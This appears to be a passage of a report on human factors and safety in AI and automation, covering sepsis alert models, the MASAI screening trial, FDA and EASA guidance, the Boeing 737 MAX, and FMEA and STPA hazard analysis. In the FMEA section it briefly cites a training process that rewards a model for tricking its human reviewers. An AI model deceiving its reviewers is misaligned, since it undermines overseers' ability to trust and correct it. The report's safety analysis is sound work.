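Testing AI tools is also difficult because the most important thing to observe is what users do when the AI is wrong, which may happen rarely. If 15 participants each reviewed ten cases with a model that erred as rarely as the one in the lung pathology trial, they would see only three or four wrong answers in total. A useful validation test therefore has to include wrong answers deliberately, as the experiments on automation bias did. This fits the FDA's advice that manufacturers consider rare situations in which an error could cause serious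 harm.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients who pass through a ward develop sepsis. A warning tool with a sensitivity of 80% flags 80% of the patients with sepsis, or 40 people. If its specificity is 90%, it doesn't flag 90% of the 950 patients without sepsis, but it wrongly flags the other 95. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are true.

Most of the tool's alarms are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 19 to 1, not because the tool is especially bad. If only 1% of patients developed sepsis, the same tool would produce 8 true alarms and 99 false ones.

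Nurses who receive many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. In one of the FDA's examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because it has raised so many false alarms before. The FDA suggests reducing false alarms, making the warning in the manual more prominent and improving training, and its own ranking implies that reducing false alarms should work best.

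Repeated scoring makes false alarms more common. A tool that recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes does so 96 times a day. If each calculation had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the calculations were independent, about 9% of healthy patients would trigger at least one false alarm each day. In reality, a patient's successive scores are similar, so fewer patients would be affected, but some would trigger false alarms repeatedly.

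### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

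Even a correct alert may add nothing to what a doctor already knows. Only 183 of the hospital stays in which the model raised an alert, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients by risk. In random pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 47%, slightly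 worse than chance, to 83% across several validations of the first version elsewhere.

These numbers no longer apply to many hospitals, because Epic released a second version of the model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. The new version also addressed criticisms of the original design, such as its use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, since a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

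Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, and the old one 65% to 84%. When the researchers set the alert threshold so that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

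MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest ranking score, 92%, but only 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, which scored 85%. The likely reason is that sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients. A hospital therefore cannot use a model's accuracy elsewhere to predict how many false alarms its nurses will face. It also cannot copy another hospital's alert threshold, since the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

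Staff still face many alerts. To catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours, they would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours and having a nurse or a team review flagged patients. Silencing repeats reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Even the new results probably overstate how well the model works, for two reasons. The researchers left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system, because those patients became ill within the first hour, before they had the blood count the model needs to be reliable. They also identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may have prompted. The study was not designed to measure whether the alerts helped patients. To find that out, researchers have to test the tool together with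 the people who respond to it.

### Testing a whole workflow

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI as part of radiologists' workflow in breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a workflow in which an AI system scored each mammogram's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

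The first analyses covered the cancers radiologists found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim check of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that in the larger group, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI and had 44% fewer readings to do.

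However, finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

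ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the trial did not establish one. There were 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and the margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show that the new workflow was not more than 20% worse, and they succeeded. It is still an impressive result, given how much less reading the radiologists did.

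The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening with AI found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), while standard reading found 262 of 355 (73.8%), a statistically significant difference. But although screening with AI found 76 more cancers, only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The remaining 65 or so extra cancers may include slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have caught anyway, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. The researchers want to follow the women through later screening rounds, which should help to settle this.

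Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Because cancer is so rare among women who come for screening, about 70% of the women called back for more tests still did not have it. The sepsis alarms in the example above had a similar problem, but false alarms in screening distract staff less. A radiologist reads the image before anyone calls the woman back, further tests then show whether she has cancer, and nobody has to interrupt other work during a night shift to respond.

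Because the trial tested the sorting of mammograms and the marking of suspicious areas together, it cannot show how much each contributed to the benefit, or how often the marks misled someone. It also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that getting started is fairly easy, since it mostly involves connecting the software to existing systems. She also said in the account published by ecancer that hospitals should monitor the AI continuously. That advice deserves at least as much attention as the ease of getting started, given how much the Epic model's performance varied between hospitals.

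### Eight principles for healthcare AI

Google's researchers developed an AI system to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, and in a test on existing images it was about as accurate as specialists. They then watched clinics in Thailand use it, and almost none of the problems they saw had to do with its accuracy on good photographs. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* recounts that poor lighting affected the photographs, and the system rejected many that human readers could have interpreted. Staff had to retake pictures while patients waited, some patients received unnecessary referrals, and slow internet connections created backlogs.

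The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) is the British professional body for the field. Its white paper, led by Mark Sujan, offers eight principles for avoiding such surprises.

The first principle is to support situation awareness, which means an AI tool should help staff understand what is happening to their patients and not weaken that understanding. The second is to assess workload, because AI can increase it as well as reduce it. MASAI's radiologists had fewer images to read, but the Thai staff had more photographs to take. The third is to guard against automation bias. The fourth is to have the AI explain its behaviour and let users question it. CIEHF expects this to reduce automation bias and support trust.

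The fifth, human-AI teaming, means that the AI should work with staff as a good colleague would, so that both have the same understanding of the situation. A sepsis tool that alerts the nurse but not the doctor she has to persuade would probably fail on this point. The sixth, training, means that staff need a basic understanding of how the AI works and regular chances to practise the skills it takes over. The seventh concerns relationships between staff and patients, which may suffer if AI keeps staff away from the bedside. The last covers ethical issues, including fairness, privacy and respect for patients' autonomy.

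These principles are a good list of things to ask about before buying a tool, but they lack the pass-or-fail criteria of a device validation test. CIEHF describes the paper as a conversation starter, not a how-to guide. The evidence behind the principles is also uneven. Explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias in experiments, while workload is easy to measure and often determines whether people use a tool as intended.

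### What the FDA asks to see

The FDA now has a clearer policy on when manufacturers should submit human factors test results. It once proposed a list of device types that would need them, but replaced the list with a risk-based approach in a 2022 draft, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). The final version came out in May 2026 and took effect on 1 August.

Under the FDA's final guidance, manufacturers work through up to four questions. They first ask whether they are changing an existing device, and then whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. The third question is whether there are new or altered critical tasks or, for a new device, any critical tasks at all. If there are, the fourth is whether the interface's complexity, its history of use and the existing safeguards call for a new validation test. The FDA added this last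 question after the draft, and Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, sees it as a response to concerns that too many products would need test data. She still advises companies to have their test results ready because, in her experience, reviewers expect to see them.

The answers place a submission in one of three categories. At a July 2026 town hall, recorded in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave examples of each. A manufacturer that replaces an infusion pump's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen should submit a full report with a new validation test. If it only enlarges the pump's reservoir, it should explain why no critical task has changed. A manufacturer that improves the algorithm in software for detecting gastrointestinal lesions, without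 changing the interface, need only submit a brief conclusion and summary.

The lesion example is questionable for AI. A better algorithm can make doctors more complacent even if the screen looks exactly the same. An improved algorithm will usually be worth having anyway, but the manufacturer can't assume the doctor's task is unchanged just because the interface is. FDA officials did stress that the categories determine only what a company submits, and that the company should consider human factors throughout development in every case. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency also discussed how to test whether users understand the information they need about the AI.

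Some AI tools do not need FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device. To qualify, it must not analyse medical images, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation somewhat, making it easier for exempt software to offer a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

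The exemption assumes that a professional who can check a recommendation will do so. In experiments, many physicians who followed wrong advice could have checked it. A validation test with realistic time pressure and a few planted errors would show whether users check the recommendations, but manufacturers of exempt software don't have to submit one.

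## How does aviation design automation and AI around the crew?

Airlines automated much of their pilots' work decades before hospitals began to use AI. An autopilot can fly most of a route, but the crew still has to know what the autopilot is doing and take over when it can't continue. Aviation engineers have had to work out how to divide tasks between crew and machine, and how to tell whether the crew can keep up.

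### Dividing the work

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model for deciding what to automate. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A sepsis alarm does most of the first two stages and leaves the last two to nurses and doctors, while an autopilot carries out a turn that the pilot has chosen.

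For choosing an action, the model uses a ten-level automation scale. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person.

Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation by its effects on the person, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then to consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. They saw a good case for heavily automating the gathering and analysis of information if the machine is reliable, but were more cautious about automating decisions that could lead to disaster. In practice, the stages overlap. A display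 that highlights one of six nearby aircraft is only analysing information, but it also strongly influences which one the pilot will worry about.

### Measuring workload and situation awareness

To find out whether a design leaves the crew with a manageable job, researchers test it with pilots in a simulator. The most common measure of workload is the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which psychologists at NASA developed in the 1980s. After a simulated flight, pilots rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they performed. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of items, they pick the one that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times the pilot picks it.

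Suppose a pilot rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, performance 40, frustration 30 and physical demand 20, and the weights in the same order are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The ratings multiplied by their weights add up to 970, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 50, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

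A low score can also be a bad sign, because a pilot who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong will probably report an easy flight. Researchers therefore measure situation awareness separately, often with a method that the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. They freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask, for example, how high the aircraft is, whether it has enough fuel to reach another airport, and which other aircraft will soon come too close. They then check the answers against the simulator's records.

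Asking pilots for facts such as their altitude is better than asking how aware they felt, since people don't know what they have missed. However, it partly tests memory. A pilot who can't recall the altitude but knows where to read it may be safe. Pilots who expect questions may also watch their instruments more closely than they would on an ordinary night flight.

### Teaching crews to question the captain

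On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. The other two flight crew members had mentioned the fuel, but they either did not grasp how little time was left or failed to make the captain act.

Crew resource management, which grew out of accidents like this one, trains crews to use every available resource, including each other. United started one of the first full programmes in 1981. Junior crew members learn to state a concern plainly, propose a solution and repeat themselves more firmly if the captain doesn't respond. Captains learn to ask for other views before committing to a plan, though they still make the final decision. Crews practise together in a simulator and discuss the flight afterwards. Aviation also has confidential reporting schemes, but reports arrive after the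 flight, too late to help that crew.

There is good evidence that the training changes how crews behave. In 2001, the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and found that trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and often worked together better in the cockpit or simulator. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

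Neither could show that the training prevents crashes. Crashes are too rare for airlines to compare trained and untrained crews, and aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same period. The best-known success is a single case from 1989, when a United DC-10 lost all its normal flight controls. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, using engine power alone. More than 180 of the 296 people aboard survived, and the captain gave much of the credit to the training. Such training probably does save lives, but the evidence for this is the change in behaviour, not accident statistics.

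### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both a false sensor reading had triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing assumed about pilots with what the pilots did.

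The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. When pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the software moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

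When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and immediately counteract it with the normal controls, without needing exceptional skill. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the requirements for the system were.

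Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but the engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, without the other alerts that the false reading would also set off.

On both accident flights, the airline pilots faced several problems at once. Around take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. After the flaps came up, the nose went down. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes before they lost control.

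Boeing's assumptions were partly right. Both crews noticed the nose dropping and used their trim switches against it. But they did not immediately identify a runaway stabiliser and begin the procedure for it. One likely reason is that Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* movement, while MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed and then started again. Boeing had also not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

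On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault and survived. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. He reported the alerts to an engineer after landing, and the aircraft crashed on its next flight. His success may show that better pilots would have prevented both crashes, as some people argue, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately, and even this crew did not.

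The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the signs of the fault and told pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash they seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Written instructions were a weak defence, which is consistent with their low place in the FDA's ranking of remedies for medical devices.

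### How fast pilots respond

The NTSB criticised the assumption that pilots would act immediately, but did not specify a number of seconds. An international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification recommended reviewing the use of three seconds for situations in which an aircraft is out of trim (Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*).

Three seconds seems too short for a problem the crew must first diagnose. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024) describes simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots took two or three seconds to notice an urgent alert, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to start doing it, for a total of 8 to 11 seconds. The Ethiopian captain began to counter the first MCAS movement about 12 seconds after it started, which is hardly slow by this standard.

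Pilots take longer to respond when automation does something they don't expect. In a 2015 French experiment reviewed by Cardosi and colleagues, an automated system levelled off a simulated aircraft during a descent to keep it from going too fast. Only 7 of 16 pilots worked out what had happened and slowed the aircraft down, and they took 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added a cue that showed the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, every pilot responded correctly and more quickly.

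Pilots respond much faster when the system prepares them. Collision-avoidance systems warn of nearby traffic before they instruct a pilot to climb or descend. In one simulator study, pilots who had 40 seconds of warning reacted to the instruction in less than two seconds on average. Receiving several of these instructions in the simulator helped, as did the fact that each one specified exactly what to do. The 737 MAX's alerts, by contrast, indicated that several readings were wrong but not that they had a common cause.

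### What the NTSB recommended and Congress changed

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The second was to do the same for all other American-certified airliners, and the third was to notify foreign regulators. The next two were to develop proper methods of testing assumptions about pilots and to require their use. The last two were to develop standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require that such systems be installed.

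The NTSB noted that the problem was older than the MAX. In 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 lost control over the Atlantic after their airspeed sensors became blocked. French investigators found that the stream of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the fault quickly. The NTSB's chairman stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions in the MAX accidents. The board didn't need to judge how well they flew, because designers are supposed to limit the consequences of human error in any case.

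Boeing also had commercial reasons to prefer favourable assumptions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around the new system. Boeing told regulators that the system's successful use on the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the FAA may not certify a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and they must reflect the scientific consensus in human factors. This ban takes effect only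 once the FAA has issued related regulations. A second provision, in effect since 27 December 2022, requires new designs to have an alerting system that separates warnings from less urgent messages and helps the crew to prioritise, but exempts designs submitted before the Act.

The Act also bars manufacturers from offering buyers rebates tied to pilot training for a new aircraft, or promising a certain amount of training without a clear disclaimer, until the FAA has decided how much training pilots need. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards.

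Realistic assumptions are harder to define. According to Cardosi and colleagues, no valid method can reliably predict how pilots will behave in actual operations. Manufacturers rarely publish their data on response times, professional test pilots don't behave like ordinary ones, and simulator results are a best case. The Act also requires the FAA to include airline pilots with varying experience when it evaluates an aircraft, but the FAA's tests of what training pilots need usually involve only two or three crews besides its own pilots. If one crew in five would misread a situation, all three crews in a test would read it correctly about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

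### Why the MAX matters for AI

MCAS was conventional software that had not learned from data, and an engineer could have read its rules and predicted exactly what it would do with a false reading. The mistake was in the assumptions about people, which a developer can get wrong with any kind of software. A company that expects a doctor to notice a wrong recommendation, or a driver to take the wheel in time, is also classifying a hazard by how it hopes the user will behave. Dobbe reports that Leveson treats an operator's error as a product of the environment, so the remedy is to change that environment.

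AI makes such assumptions harder to test. Boeing's engineers could have listed the effects of a faulty sensor and put all of them in the simulator. Developers of a neural network often can't list the ways it may fail, so they can't reproduce what the crew would see in each case.

### Europe's levels for AI

Companies are exploring AI that would use cockpit cameras to spot other aircraft, detect conflicts for air traffic controllers and find debris on runways (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts such systems into four levels by their relationship to the person using them. At Level 0, AI gathers or analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, who still decides. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and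 at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation Updated Concept Paper* (2024) lists radio call recognition as an example of Level 1, and automatic taxiing and a virtual copilot as examples of Level 2. Like the older ten-point scale, EASA's levels show who acts but not how hard the remaining human work is. Level 2 may well be the hardest for people, because they must supervise a machine that usually works.

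EASA's human factors guidance requires applicants to give people a clear and workable role, with suitable training, responsibilities, alerts and ways to override the system and recover from its failures. The agency says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. MCAS would have done badly by that standard, since the pilots had almost nothing to do when it worked and far too much when it failed. EASA has also moved over-reliance on AI from its ethics guidance to its human factors guidance, which makes it a matter for designers.

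EASA has begun turning these ideas into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to apply the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest technical guidance, which covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The agency's account of its AI work for the September conference lists no formal opinion, the document it would use to send new rules to the European Commission.

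### The American roadmap

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* resembles the European approach in many ways. Both agencies want to start with low-risk uses and require more evidence as the risk increases, and both have set requirements project by project while there are no general rules. The FAA would treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human factors issues unless AI adds a new risk, so the lessons of the MAX apply without a special AI rule.

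The two agencies differ most over whether AI can be a member of the team. EASA's guidance for Level 2 includes "human-AI teaming". The FAA insists that AI is a tool. In its view, AI can perform the functions of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, though it may change what the crew has to do.

The FAA gives two reasons not to talk about AI as a person. Doing so blurs who is responsible, which should be the designer unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. It also encourages pilots to expect AI to fail in the ways humans do. A human copilot who describes the weather fluently can probably also tell that a runway is blocked, but the captain can't infer that from a language model's fluency.

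This warning is sound, and it applies both to a virtual copilot and to the British principle that healthcare AI should work with staff as a good colleague would. But whatever its designers call it, a system that proposes diverting to another airport still needs a way to explain the proposal and handle the captain's disagreement. Helpfully, EASA asks for both directly in its guidance.

### Why systems that keep learning are hard to certify

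A regulator certifies a particular design based on evidence about that design, and testing alone can't supply enough evidence. Engineers aim to keep the rate of failures that could destroy an airliner below about one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight.

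Developers of aviation software rely heavily on showing how they built the system. They trace each part of the software to a requirement, and each requirement to something the aircraft has to do. They can't do this for a neural network produced by machine learning, because nobody chose its thousands of weights to meet particular requirements. This is a problem even for what the FAA calls *learned* AI, which engineers train beforehand and then leave unchanged, though at least the system they test is the one that flies. The newest standard for collision avoidance, ACAS X, uses risk models that its developers produced with machine learning.

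*Learning* AI keeps changing in service, so the evidence gathered before certification no longer describes the system in use. The AI may get worse, for example by learning from faulty or unrepresentative data. Two initially identical aircraft could come to behave differently if they learned from different routes. Pilots need to know how the automation works and how it fails, but their simulator training would go out of date without anyone telling them.

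The FAA says that it can't approve every version of a system that keeps learning in service and would have to assess the learning process. That might require new rules, such as constant monitoring or repeated certification. In 2024 the FAA thought that regulators might agree within three to five years on methods for the most critical systems that are fixed after training. It expected systems that keep learning to remain at an early stage of research for more than three years, and gave them lower priority. In the meantime, a manufacturer can collect data in service, retrain the system on the ground and submit the new version for approval. How often it can do this depends on how long it takes to produce the safety evidence for each version.

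## How can hazards be found before a system is in use?

Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, but they misjudged what the pilots would see and do. Engineers have methods for finding such mistakes before there is a product to test. Researchers have tried two of the best known on AI: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), whose manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

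### Looking for parts that fail

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and ask how each could fail. For each failure, they record the effect, the cause and the controls that might reveal it. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers then score each failure. They rate the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the difficulty of detecting it, each from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. They address the failures with the highest numbers first.

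Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that drafts medication orders for a doctor to sign. One possible failure is a dose ten times too high. The engineers might rate it 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get 72. Another possible failure is a screen that often freezes, which might be rated 4, 9 and 2, also giving 72. Because a possibly fatal error and a nuisance can get the same score, engineers also have to look at severity separately.

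The ratings can also be little more than guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a training process that rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers. It suggests a likelihood of "low but non-zero", which could mean a rating of 1 or 4.

A bigger problem for software is that an accident can happen when no part has failed. Thomas (2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer disabled the thruster while the craft was in the air. The software worked as designed, but it had wrong information about where the spacecraft was. Dobbe reports Leveson's conclusion that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a lift that stops whenever it detects a fault may be unreliable, but it is safe.

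Engineers can extend a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to cover people. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes automation bias and unclear lines of escalation among the conditions to look for. But engineers still work through a list of parts or steps, and the method doesn't prompt them to consider how those parts or steps interact.

### Looking for unsafe control

In STPA, analysts look for unsafe control instead of broken parts. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the process. Accidents often happen when this model is wrong, as it was at Three Mile Island.

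STPA suits software and people because neither usually fails the way a pump does. A program doesn't wear out, but it carries out its instructions even in situations its designers never considered. A person who causes an accident has often made a reasonable decision based on what the screen showed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists poor timing and mistaken assumptions between parts of a system among the causes that analysts can find with STPA.

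Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify how each control action could be unsafe, and work out why a controller might take an unsafe action.

### A worked example

An invented assistant that drafts medication orders can serve as an example, though a real analysis would be much longer. The main loss to prevent is the death or injury of a patient. A hazard, in Leveson's sense, is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The two most important hazards here are an active order for an unsafe drug or dose and a missing order for a drug the patient needs. Neither always causes harm, since a pharmacist may notice the problem in time. Analysts define hazards this way because the hospital can control its orders but not every condition that determines whether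 an error harms a patient.

The doctor is the main controller. Her control action is to sign an order, which goes to the pharmacy and then to a nurse, who gives the drug. She gets feedback from blood results, nurses' notes and what she sees at the bedside. The assistant affects both her feedback and her control action, because it selects information from the patient's record and proposes the order. The doctor's process model includes her beliefs about the patient and about what the assistant has checked. The assistant's process model is the information it retrieved from the record when it drafted the order.

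Analysts shouldn't assume that the doctor is really in control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that when a hospital requires doctors to use an AI warning system, the AI can in effect become the controller. Something similar may happen when a doctor has 40 drafts to sign before her ward round.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists five parts of a well-written unsafe control action: who acts, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because an action such as signing an order isn't dangerous in itself. The table gives one example of each type of error.

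| Type of error | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The doctor does not sign an antibiotic order when the patient has sepsis. | No order for a needed drug |
| Wrongly given | The doctor signs an order for the usual dose of a blood thinner when the patient's kidneys are failing. | Unsafe drug or dose |
| Wrong timing or order | The doctor signs an order for a new blood thinner before stopping the old one. | Unsafe drug or dose |
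| Wrong duration | The doctor leaves a potassium order running after the patient's level has returned to normal. | Unsafe drug or dose |

A team that checked only the quality of the assistant's drafts could easily overlook the missing antibiotic, because there may be no draft to check. It could also overlook the potassium order, which was correct when the doctor signed it.

A competent doctor might sign the order for the usual dose of the blood thinner because she doesn't know that the draft relies on an outdated kidney result. Some of these drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so in a patient with kidney failure they build up and can cause severe bleeding. Suppose the assistant wrote the draft at 7 a.m. using the previous day's kidney result, which was normal. At 9 a.m. the laboratory posted a much worse result, and the doctor signs at 11. Her screen shows the drug, the dose and a button,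 but not the kidney result or the age of the data behind the draft. She believes the assistant checks the latest results when she signs, but it checked them only when it wrote the draft. The last few hundred drafts were fine, so she has had no reason to doubt it.

She is also short of time. If she has 20 minutes to sign 40 drafts, she has 30 seconds for each. If opening the laboratory results in another window takes a minute, she can check at most half of the drafts.

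No part of the system has failed. The laboratory posted its result, the assistant followed its specification, and the doctor signed for a dose that would have been right the day before. The analysts can still derive several requirements from these causes:

- When the doctor signs, the assistant must compare the draft with the latest results and withdraw it if a relevant result has changed.
- The screen must show the kidney result and its time next to the dose.
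- If there is no recent kidney result, the assistant must leave the dose blank.
- The hospital must measure how long it takes to check a draft and give doctors enough time to do it.

The requirement about time applies to the hospital's managers, and a team that examined only the software would probably not have written it.

The analysts then repeat the process, because every safeguard adds a control action that can itself be unsafe. If the assistant withdraws an urgent order after the doctor has moved on to other work, the patient may get no drug. The assistant therefore has to alert her, and such alerts must be rare enough that she still reads them. Usability tests with doctors would show whether the new design works in practice.

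### How the methods have fared on AI

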